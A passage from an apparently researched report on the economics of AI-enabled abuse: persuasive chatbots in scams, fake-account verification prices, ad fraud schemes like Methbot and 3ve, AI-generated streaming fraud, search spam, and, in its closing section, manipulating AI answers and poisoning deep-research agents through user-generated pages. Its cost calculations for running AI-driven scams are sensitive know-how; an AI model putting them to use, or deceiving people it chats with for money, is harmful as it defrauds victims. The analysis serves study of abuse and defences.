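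The AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters vanished when it had to keep to human message lengths and typing speeds. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost at once. The advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. An operator therefore loses little persuasive power by lying, and no human it could hire would type as fast as a model.

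These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that pays for persuasion months before an election therefore loses most of the benefit, but fading matters little to a fraudster, who collects the money during the conversation.

There is less evidence on money, but it points the same way. In the same study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than an unrelated chat did, and professional canvassers raised 7 pence more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that 61% of people picked a sponsored book after chatting with an AI that promoted it. In the two comparison groups without a pitch, 22% and 27% picked one,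 compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The closest thing to a test of fraud is a study by Gressel and colleagues, who gave 22 volunteers two online friends for a week without telling them that one was an AI. On the last day, each friend asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers installed the app the AI recommended, and four installed the one the human recommended. The sample is tiny, and the two friends recommended different apps. The humans were also university staff with six hours of training, so real scammers might well do better.

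All of this evidence comes from text exchanges with strangers who had agreed to take part in a study. In that setting, AI agents now appear to be more persuasive than humans.

### What a fake account costs

An operator with a cheap and persuasive agent still needs accounts to run it on. Most platforms verify new users by texting them a code, so each account needs a working phone number. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number just long enough to receive the code. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured this market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). Their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

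The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the average price of verifying an account in the year to July 2025. The researchers identified 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic and computed the price from four of them at a time. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the UK and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. Meta was one of the cheapest platforms, at a global average of 8 cents, and TikTok cost 11 cents. Telegram, at 89 cents, and WhatsApp, at $1.02, were among the most expensive.

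A working account can cost more than the list price because verification can fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the use of virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, instead of physical SIM cards.

The team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link to elections on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest this is because WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, so an influence campaign needs local accounts, whereas a Facebook account from anywhere will do. The index can't identify buyers, so the researchers infer the political motive from the timing. The rises suggest that vendors cannot supply unlimited local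 numbers at the same price. But a 15% rise adds only about 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp account, which would hardly deter a funded campaign.

Suppose somebody runs the free-furniture fraud in the United States with one of the cheaper models. The seller's side of a conversation costs about 0.4 cents in tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Verifying an account costs 26 cents on average in the United States and works nine times in ten, so each usable account costs about 29 cents. If the account completes *n* conversations before the marketplace closes it, each conversation costs 0.4 + 29/*n* cents.

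| Conversations per account | Tokens (cents) | Account (cents) | Account's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 29 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 7% |

The account costs more than running the agent unless it lasts for about 70 conversations. An account used to sell furniture that never arrives attracts complaints quickly, so it probably lasts for fewer. With the provider whose numbers work only 21% of the time, at the same list price, the threshold would be about 310 conversations. A human seller who earned $3 an hour and spent ten minutes on each buyer would cost 50 cents a conversation, which is more than the account costs even if it lasts for only one. Using an agent therefore makes the account, rather than labour, the main running cost.

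Accounts make up an even larger share of the cost if the operator has to write to strangers first. If an account lasts for 100 opening messages and one gets a reply, it supports only one conversation. The account then costs 29 cents per conversation, compared with 0.4 cents for the conversation itself.

But 29 cents per conversation is also tiny next to a $35 payment. The fraud would break even if one conversation in 120 led to a payment, so the cost of tokens and phone checks can't explain why there isn't far more of it. The limit must be something the example leaves out, such as the number of people who want a patio set, how long a listing stays up, or the payment accounts. Like Herley's money mules, a payment account can receive only a limited number of transfers before complaints arrive. Suppose an account costs $20 and receives four payments before the provider freezes it. That adds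 $5 per payment, which is more than the tokens and marketplace accounts together, even if each marketplace account lasts for ten conversations and only one conversation in 100 succeeds.

### Buying attention

People who answer a furniture listing come to the seller, but most persuasion campaigns have to find their audience, and sceptics of the flood scenario argue that this was always the expensive part. To estimate the cost, Chen and colleagues (the 2025 study of campaign videos) spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat with a political chatbot, and 55 people sent it at least one message. Each conversation cost about $3.63 for the ad and 5 cents for the model.

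Their experiment suggested that about five more people in 100 would still support the policy a month after such a chat, at a cost of $74 per persuaded voter. Paying people $1 to talk lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, lowered it to $48. The team estimated that ordinary video advertising costs about $100 per persuaded voter. The model accounts for $1 of the $74, so a free model would hardly change the cost.

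The estimate for ads depends heavily on how much of an ad's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts for this share and got answers from 1% to 60%. They used 1% for ads but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. At the median answer of 14%, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 by video, compared with $74 by chatbot. If the chatbot became more persuasive and its lasting effect grew by half, its cost would fall to about $49, which is still more than video.

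Recruitment also limits how many people a chatbot can persuade. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers calculate that reaching half of all American adults this way would win about 57,000 votes, and they think this may be an upper limit because people respond better to ads from a university.

A chatbot's owner already has an audience, but covert persuasion may do little to change users' views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For some participants, the assistant argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation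 on the same subject, held at the end with a different group, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. But the arguments also had little effect on the people who received them. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving at least one moved people by about 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. One likely explanation is that the mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users with more openings heard more of these arguments but weren't more persuaded. People in the stealth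 group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so the company would have lost goodwill for a tiny effect.

The objection is therefore strong for attempts to change the opinions of people who weren't looking for an argument, but weaker for fraud. An election campaign needs the attention of thousands of people, while a romance scammer can make a living from a handful, and most of his targets have already shown interest by answering. Velez and colleagues also found that persuasion worked well once a real conversation had begun.

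### Cheap text and cheap defences

Sceptics are right that cheaper text matters little for opening messages, which cost almost nothing even before language models. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which ten euros bought about 200 fake comments on a typical post, and workers in the scam compounds pasted from scripts. Cheaper text matters more for later replies, because no script anticipates everything that a lonely or suspicious person might say, and somebody had to be awake to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that this back-and-forth was more persuasive than a well-written message from the same model.

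Defenders can use AI too. A platform or bank could have a model read suspicious messages about as cheaply as an operator can write them, and it can see many accounts at once, while each target sees only one chat. But reading messages helps only if the fraud is visible in the text. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of them. Most of such a conversation is ordinary friendly talk, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also flag many real friendships. Defenders probably gain more from looking at how accounts behave and where money goes than from reading messages.

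### What follows for mass and targeted abuse

Agents change the costs very little for operators who send one-way messages in bulk. In the earlier example of parcel-fee texts, cutting the cost of writing to zero barely moved the break-even rate, because phone numbers made up most of the cost. Varied wording could make a bigger difference. Some of the insiders described early trials in which a model wrote a different greeting for each target. If differently worded messages get past filters more often or keep accounts active longer, the operator gains more from better delivery than from cheaper writing.

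AI agents change targeted abuse more, mostly by making smaller sums worth pursuing. If one conversation in 100 ends in a payment, an operator who spends $20 on each conversation needs $2,000 from every victim to break even. One who spends 30 cents, accounts included, needs $30. Operators can then use a patient, responsive seller even for frauds over a delivery fee, and can profitably keep talking to the poor or slow-to-answer people whom compound workers used to drop. Personalization here mostly means spending time with the victim, since tailored arguments added so little in the trials. An agent can ask after someone's mother every evening for six weeks, and the cost no longer depends on wages.

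Operations that grew this way would soon need more of the things agents don't supply, such as specialists to take the money, payment accounts to receive it and phone numbers. If many operators expanded at once, the prices of these would probably rise, as the price of WhatsApp and Telegram verifications did before elections, and the sellers would keep part of what the operators save on labour. Fraudsters still have the most to gain, because their victims pay during the conversation. People who sell political persuasion have less to gain, because their clients would still spend nearly all their money on finding people willing to talk, and most of the effect would be gone within a year.

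## Money from advertisers and royalties: fake traffic and sites built for ads

A fraudster with a cheap AI agent still has to persuade each person who pays him, but an operator who earns from advertising can skip that step because the advertiser's software buys ad space without anyone at the company seeing the page. Playing one's own songs on a music service to collect royalties works in much the same way. In both businesses, each view or play earns a tiny payment, and the operator profits if he can produce them for less than they bring in.

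### Following one advertising dollar

When a reader opens a slideshow about former child actors, the site offers its ad space for sale while the photograph is still loading. A *supply-side platform*, which sells space on behalf of websites, passes the offer to an exchange, where *demand-side platforms* bid on behalf of advertisers. A car insurer bidding through one of these platforms set its rules weeks ago, so nobody there decides to buy this particular space. The winning ad loads a moment later. The industry calls this automated buying "programmatic" advertising.

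In a 2023 study, the Association of National Advertisers tracked $123 million of programmatic spending by 21 marketers. Of every dollar entering a demand-side platform, 29 cents went to transaction costs, mostly fees for the demand-side and supply-side platforms. Another 35 cents bought ads that were unviewable or unmeasurable, ads loaded for invalid traffic, and ads on made-for-advertising sites. The remaining 36 cents effectively reached consumers. The $123 million bought 35.5 billion ad views, at an average cost of about a third of a cent each.

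The site earns money for each view or click, and the platforms usually take a percentage of the price. Everyone in the chain except the advertiser therefore makes money from a fake view, unless somebody spots it and demands a refund. Those who profit also tend to know the most about where the traffic came from. The site's owner knows whether he bought his visitors and from whom. The platforms see a description of the page and the visitor's device, much of it supplied by the seller, and the advertiser sees a report. The advertiser can hire a verification company, whose code loads with the ad and tests whether a person seems to be using the browser, but nobody investigates individual views that cost a third of a cent each.

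### Fraud and poor value

In ad fraud, advertisers pay for views that no real person had, and prosecutors can go after the people responsible. Made-for-advertising sites show ads to real people, but the views are worth little. Such a site, for example a slideshow with four ads on every screen, is generally legal, so an advertiser who dislikes it has to stop buying ads there.

Some cases fall between fake traffic and sites built for ads. An ad hidden under another ad is invalid traffic even though the reader is real. If ads reload every few seconds while a reader looks at one photograph, each may count as a valid view, because the usual industry standard for a display ad requires only that half of it stay on screen for one second. Such views are almost useless to the advertiser.

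A site owner can also show ads to bots without meaning to. Suppose he buys a thousand visits from a broker and 400 of them come from bots. The ad views from those 400 visits are invalid whether or not he knew, but he committed fraud only if he knew or chose not to find out. An owner who pays a tenth of the usual price for visitors has good reason to suspect bots, but he also has a financial incentive not to ask.

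### Buying visitors and selling their attention

The slideshow's owner pays for visitors and sells their attention to advertisers for more than he paid. Traders call this kind of profit, from a gap between two prices, arbitrage. For each thousand visits:

profit = *s* × *r* − *t* − *w*

Here *s* is the number of screens an average visitor opens, *r* is the ad income per thousand screens, *t* is the price of a thousand visits, and *w* is the cost of writing the article divided by the number of visits it receives.

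Suppose visitors open 15 screens on average, each screen has four ads, and the owner receives $1 per thousand ads. That is less than the average of $4.42 per thousand that advertisers paid in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA (2026), because slideshow space sells for less than average and the platforms take their fees first. A thousand visits then show 60,000 ads and bring in $60. The visits cost five cents each, or $50 per thousand. A freelancer charges $100 for an article that receives 20,000 visits, which adds $5 per thousand.

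| Per thousand visits | Ad income | Visits | Writing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writer | $60 | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| AI writing at $1 an article | $60 | $50 | $0.05 | $9.95 |
| Freelance writer, ad prices down a fifth | $48 | $50 | $5 | −$7 |
| AI writing, ad prices down a fifth | $48 | $50 | $0.05 | −$2.05 |
| AI writing, bot visits at $2 per thousand | $60 | $2 | $0.05 | $57.95 |

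Cutting the cost of writing to almost nothing nearly doubles the profit, but only because the profit was so small. The main cost is getting visitors. A one-fifth fall in ad prices reduces profit by more than the cheaper writing adds, and a fall that size is not unusual. The average price in the ANA's data dropped from $5.55 to $4.42 in a single quarter.

Competition could also take away most of the gain. Switching from a freelancer to AI raises the owner's break-even price for a thousand visits from $55 to $59.95. If every slideshow owner switches and bids for the same readers, the news sites and social networks that sell the visits will collect much of the saving.

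Cheap writing makes a bigger difference to how many articles are worth publishing. Each thousand visits leaves the operator $10 before the cost of writing, so a $100 article needs 10,000 visits to break even and a $1 article needs only 100. At $1 each, an operator can afford to publish a thousand slideshows on subjects as obscure as the cast of a forgotten regional soap opera. The effect is greater still when visitors are free, as they are when they come from a search engine. If each of those visitors opens one screen with four ads, a $100 article needs 25,000 visits to break even and a $1 article needs 250.

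The last row of the table shows why ad fraud is tempting. Replacing people with bots saves $48 per thousand visits, about ten times as much as replacing the writer. The bot price is invented, but the result would hold at five times that price. The row omits the chance that someone notices the fraud and refuses to pay.

### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov ran a business of this kind from September 2014 to December 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, his company, Media Methane, posed as an advertising network and took money from other networks to place ads, mainly video, on websites. Instead, Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centres and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages. The scheme became known as Methbot.

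Zhukov's software imitated people browsing, using internet addresses that he had falsely registered as belonging to homes and businesses. He also falsely told buyers that their ads were appearing on the sites of more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*. Advertisers will generally pay more to appear beside a newspaper article than on an unknown site.

Companies paid more than $7 million for these ads. If all the servers ran the whole time, each brought in about $125 a month. Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million, so the servers, addresses and programmers must have cost little compared with the income.

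The second scheme, 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), used other people's computers. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in both cases in 2018. Its *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* alleges that three men gained access to more than 1.7 million infected machines between December 2015 and October 2018. Hidden browsers on those machines loaded ads on fabricated pages without the owners' knowledge. Businesses paid more than $29 million for these ad views.

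The $29 million that advertisers paid comes to about $17 per infected computer. A computer would have had to send more than four million pharmacy emails to earn that much at the Storm botnet's rate of commission. The comparison is rough, because the operators didn't receive everything advertisers paid, and the number of infected computers probably changed from month to month. But the gap is so wide that fake ad views very likely earned much more per computer than pill spam.

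The FBI took control of 31 web domains and searched 89 servers, and police abroad arrested three of the eight defendants. The charges over 3ve were unproven when the department announced them. A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021 of wire fraud, money laundering and two counts of conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. Prosecution did not end Methbot, which had stopped almost two years before Zhukov's arrest, whereas the 3ve arrests came together with the seizure of the network.

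### A public list of sellers

Buyers can detect a false page name much more easily than a false viewer. In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, introduced ads.txt, a text file that a publisher posts at a fixed place on its website, listing every company allowed to sell its ad space and the account number each one uses. When someone offers space on a newspaper's site, the buyer's software can look up the newspaper's file and reject the offer if the seller's account is missing. Media Methane would presumably have been missing from the files of all 6,000 sites it imitated.

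The list works only if publishers post it and buyers check it, and the 3ve defendants allegedly carried on until October 2018, more than a year after its introduction. It also does nothing about bots, and a made-for-advertising site can publish an accurate ads.txt file that names its own sellers. When the list works, an operator can no longer pose as a well-known newspaper, so he has to sell fake views on an unknown site for less money while his costs stay the same.

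### The fall in made-for-advertising spending

Advertisers have cut their spending on made-for-advertising sites without court action. These sites took about 15% of the programmatic spending that the ANA audited in 2023. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported that the median advertiser's share had fallen to 0.8% by the second quarter of 2025. It fell to a record low of 0.39% in the third quarter (ANA, 2025), then rose to 1.1% in early 2026.

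One cause of the fall was better information. The ANA's quarterly benchmark uses records of individual ad views, which show an advertiser where its money went. KampaignLab's *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), a marketing blog post, credits the fall to buyers who read those records and excluded the sites they found. The insurer could always have avoided the slideshow, but it needed a list showing that its ads ran there.

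Advertisers also moved spending from open marketplaces, where any advertiser can bid for space, to private marketplaces, which admit only selected buyers. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the 2023 study, noted that 59% of spending went to open marketplaces and that these usually carry more made-for-advertising views. By the third quarter of 2025, 81.6% of spending went to private marketplaces. Streaming television, where apps have no slideshow pages, received 45.6%.

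Because spending has shifted to television, the two figures cover different things. The 2023 study looked at the open web. If the 0.39% is a share of all spending, including television, it is roughly 0.7% of non-television spending, which is still a fall of about 95%.

A more serious limitation is that the data come from advertisers who chose to take part, and who presumably care more than most about where their ads appear. Even so, Digiday reported that some of them still spent as much as 28.7% of their budget on these sites. The share rose to 1.1% in early 2026 as the number of participants grew from 54 to 86, so the rise could reflect newcomers who were less careful about where their ads ran, a real revival of these sites, or both. The ANA describes AI slop as an emerging type of made-for-advertising content. It also says the share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025, whereas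 Digiday reported 0.8% for the second quarter, but both are far below 15%.

Ads on these sites looked cheap but cost advertisers more in the end. In early 2026 the ANA compared what its better-performing and worse-performing advertisers paid for a thousand ads that were viewable, measurable, free of fraud and not on a made-for-advertising site. The better group paid $7.46 and the worse group paid $19.04. Counting all ads, the two groups' prices per thousand differed by only $1.95.

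Losing these buyers affects the slideshow's owner in the same way as the fall in ad prices in the table. His profit is already close to zero, so losing only some of his advertisers could put him out of business. KampaignLab says the number of such sites still grew in 2025. That could also be true, since an operator who pays $1 an article loses little by starting a site that fails.

### Why loss totals need care

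Estimates of what advertisers lose to fraud often come from companies that sell protection against it, and these companies benefit when the estimates are high. Even accurate figures can mislead when they measure something other than money lost.

The ad fraud network 3ve shows how far request counts can overstate losses. White Ops, the security company that helped Google and the FBI take the network down, said it generated 3 to 12 billion requests a day to sell fake advertising. At the ANA's 2023 average price, even 3 billion views a day would cost advertisers more than $10 million daily. Three days of that would exceed the $29 million that prosecutors attributed to the scheme over almost three years, and the total for the whole period would be more than a hundred times the prosecutors' figure. The request count and the $29 million may both be right, because a request is only an offer to sell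 an ad, and many offers find no buyer. The indictment may also cover only part of the network.

Totals for "waste" are also easy to misread. MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years* reported a rise from $20 billion to $26.8 billion over the same two years in which the made-for-advertising share fell sharply. The ANA's total measures inefficiency in general, not theft, so it includes ads that real people scrolled past too quickly. It can also rise because the whole market grows.

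Court figures have the opposite weakness, because they count money that actually changed hands, but only in schemes that investigators found. Claims of displacement, where fraud moves elsewhere when one route closes, are even harder to check. In MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026), advertising executives warn that mobile ad fraud has "exploded". Some of the money may have moved to mobile, but the industry is asking app stores to do more, which gives it a reason to sound alarmed.

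### When the visitor is someone's shopping agent

The assistant that opened a page with fourteen ads while looking for walking boots produced invalid traffic under the Media Rating Council's existing rules. Rijo reports that while the Council prepares its first AI standards, auditors check how measurement companies use AI against seven existing rulebooks and nine principles. The second phase of the new standards is due by mid-2027.

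Agent traffic is growing quickly. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) describes data from HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots. On the sites it protects, agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times the September level and about eight times the August level. About 85% of the requests went to product and search pages, and 1.9% reached a checkout. Even basic counts vary between security companies. HUMAN put one agent, Meta's Muse, at 59% of agent traffic in October, after an earlier estimate of 72%. DataDome put it at 33% of a narrower category in September, but had detected it for only nine days of that month.

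Whether an agent's visit should count depends on what the advertiser agreed to pay for. If the advertiser pays per view, the visit should be labeled invalid, because no person saw the ad. If it pays a commission on each sale, an agent's order should count like any other. Paying per click is harder to judge, because an agent's click might lead to a purchase or might be one of forty it makes while comparing prices. Shops sell sponsored places on the product and search pages that agents visit most.

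If advertisers aren't billed for agents' views, a site owner gains nothing by sending agents to his own pages, and nobody has to work out whose agent made a visit, though publishers can object that they pay to serve the page and receive nothing. Advertisers shouldn't penalize a site for agents' visits. An advertiser who withdraws over a high rate of invalid traffic, as one of Salon's did, may be punishing an honest magazine.

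### Songs that nobody hears

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used fake plays to draw money from music services' royalty pools from about 2017 to 2024. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes his own calculations.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a breakdown. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock. At an estimated half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day and $1.2 million a year. Each account would bring in about $95 a month, many times what a place on a family subscription plan costs. From 2020 to 2023 he spent more than $1.3 million of the royalties on debit cards to pay for the accounts and promote the scheme.

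This profit is possible because an account can take far more out of the pool than it pays in. If the service instead divided each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played, a bot account could never earn back more than its own fee. To profit, the operator would have to hijack accounts that other people pay for. Social networks that pay people for posts from a shared pool have a similar weakness.

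Smith was limited by his supply of songs. A few tracks with millions of plays each would have attracted attention, so he needed to spread the plays over a very large catalogue. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote in May 2019. From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week. Their contract gave the company $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was more, for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. By June 2019 Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, of which the company's chief executive and a music promoter each received 10%, or about $22,000 a month between them.

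Cheap content therefore helped Smith much more than it helps the slideshow's owner. The owner has to keep readers clicking, and readers are expensive, while Smith only needed many songs under different names. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play.

The scheme attracted suspicion. One distribution company warned Smith in March 2018. That October, after several streaming services had reported abuse, it told him it planned to remove his music. A streaming platform accused him in March 2019. Smith denied everything each time, and the scheme continued for another five years. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports that in April 2023 his songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's.

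Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. It did affect them, though each probably lost too little to notice.

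Zhukov received ten years in prison for a similar amount, although he had gone to trial and the jury also convicted him of money laundering. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court in Smith's case that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. That perception had some basis, since Smith's conviction was the first of its kind in the United States.

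Making songs has become much easier since Smith started. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, and it excludes plays it identifies as fake from royalty payments. Fake plays of AI songs therefore made up at most about 2.6% of all plays on the service.

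Deezer concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud. The figures don't establish that, because 85% is a share of plays, not of tracks. A few operators with large bot networks could account for most of the plays, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody listens to. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Deleting unplayed tracks saves Deezer storage costs, but an operator who can replace them for almost nothing loses little.

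## Money from rankings: search spam and the manipulation of AI answers

A spam web page can be as cheap to replace as an AI-generated song, but its income depends on its place in search results. The slideshow's owner paid five cents for each visitor, but a page that ranks first for "best cordless drill" gets visitors for free, and many of them are ready to buy. Its owner can show them ads or link to a shop that pays a commission on each order. Businesses therefore spend heavily on search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making pages rank higher, most of which is legitimate. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, cite an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the industry.

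A search engine can end this income by demoting the site, which means moving its pages so far down the results that few people see them. The payoff of a spam site is therefore:

profit = *y* × *L* − *B*

Here *y* is the site's daily income, *L* is the number of days before demotion, and *B* is the cost of building it.

Suppose a site of 100 articles gets 5,000 visits a day from search, and each visitor sees one screen with four ads. At $1 per thousand ads shown, the site earns $20 a day. The web address and hosting cost $50. Freelancers charge $100 an article, while AI writing costs $1 an article.

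| | Freelance writers | AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the site | $10,050 | $150 |
| Days needed to break even | 503 | 8 |
| Profit if the site lasts 600 days | $1,950 | $11,850 |
| Profit if the site lasts 60 days | −$8,850 | $1,050 |

Demotion after 60 days ruins an operator who paid freelancers, but one who used AI can put up another site. Ten such sites in a row earn $10,500 over 600 days, so cutting each site's life by nine tenths reduces this operator's profit by only 11%.

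In the example, a new site ranks from its first day, but most new sites need time to rank. A site that lasts 60 days and ranks only for the last ten earns $200 and makes a $50 profit. AI has not shortened this wait, so operators pay to avoid it. Some take over expired web addresses that still have a good reputation, and others rent space on a site that search engines already trust.

### Google's crackdowns since 2011

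The content farms of the late 2000s paid freelancers, so their costs were like those in the first column of the table, and each article had to earn money for a long time. In February 2011 Google released a ranking change, later known as Panda, that pushed down low-quality sites and, according to Google, noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. That figure doesn't measure how much income the farms lost, but a farm that had paid for thousands of articles could not cheaply start again.

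In *Prediction*, the search consultant Lily Ray (2026) lists Panda among the biggest updates in Google's history. She has seen dozens of sites that only experimented with questionable tactics suffer almost as much as pure spam sites. The formula suggests that the owners of these sites lose more money than spammers do, because an honest owner's site usually costs far more to replace.

AI writing moved spam into the second column. In 2023 the marketer Jake Ward copied the topics of Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles for a startup called Causal. According to Rijo, Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. At the ad prices in the example, those visits would earn $14,400, against $1,800 for the writing. By mid-December, Causal was getting about 190,000 visits, less than a third of its early October figure, even though Google did not yet have a policy naming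 the practice.

Google announced that policy, on scaled content abuse, in March 2024, together with rules against exploiting expired web addresses and rented reputations. The ranking update released alongside them took 45 days, which Ray calls the longest on record. Elizabeth Tucker, a Google director, projected a 40% reduction in low-quality, unoriginal content in search results, and in April Google reported 45%. Google measured this itself, and the total included the effect of its earlier efforts. The figure also measures what searchers see, not what operators earn. If every AI site in the example lost 45% of its income, a site that lasted 60 days would still make $510.

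A finding of scaled content abuse can reduce an operator's other income. Google bars its own ads from the offending pages. Since December 2024, it has also rejected ads that lead to pages it has removed from search by hand, so the operator can't buy Google ads to replace the lost visitors.

Google released four spam updates in 2026, up from one in 2025. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google attributes the increase to there being far more new content than before. The August update covered all languages and regions and added no new policy categories (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*). The trade site Search Engine Land reported that the August update affected rankings more than normal.

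Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that the gap between updates had shrunk to 37 days by the autumn. Even if every update caught every AI site in the example, a site that launched just after one update and ranked immediately would earn $740 before the next, about five times its cost. If it took 30 days to rank, it would earn $140 and lose $10. Frequent updates therefore reduce profits much more when new sites have to wait for a good ranking.

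### Renting a trusted site's reputation

Renting space on a trusted site removes that wait. A coupon company might pay a newspaper to host its pages, which rank well because of the newspaper's journalism. Google calls this site reputation abuse, and the trade calls it parasite SEO. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), Google warns that moving penalised pages to another part of the same site does not solve the problem and may lead to broader action. Moving them to another established site resolves the problem for the first host, and the tenant can carry on if it finds a new host willing to take the same risk.

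Publishers objected that Google was penalising a legitimate business. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships as ordinary sources of income for news organisations. A manual demotion, which a human reviewer applies to a particular site, could remove such content from search almost overnight. The European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

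Google partly conceded. Since 30 August 2026, its manual demotions under this policy have not affected searches made in the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein. Google may instead separate the rented section from its host, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google repeats its concern that an overbroad reading of the Act could stop it from addressing real threats. The Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applies it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026).

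Suppose a coupon section earns $1,000 a day on the newspaper's reputation and would earn $100 a day on its own. A demotion might cut its income to nearly nothing, while separation cuts it to $100 a day. Separation seems fairer because it removes only the income that came from the newspaper's reputation. But Google has given no timetable, and if separation takes 60 days, the section earns $54,000 more than it would have on its own. The tenant also risks losing only that advantage, so it has little reason not to try again elsewhere.

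### How web pages steer AI answers

Many people now ask an AI assistant instead of reading a list of links. The assistant turns the question into searches, selects some pages, and passes their text or a short extract to a language model, which writes a single answer. To influence the answer, an operator has to get the assistant to select a page and the model to repeat its claim. Businesses call this generative engine optimisation (GEO). Authoritative language, quotations and statistics can help a page appear in answers, whether or not they are honest.

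In May 2026, Google extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech study by Zhang and colleagues as a reason to doubt that Google can enforce the policy at the source.

The study tested three open-source research agents, which run many searches for each question and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where the public writes the content. The same few pages came up repeatedly, so a single page could still matter despite the many searches.

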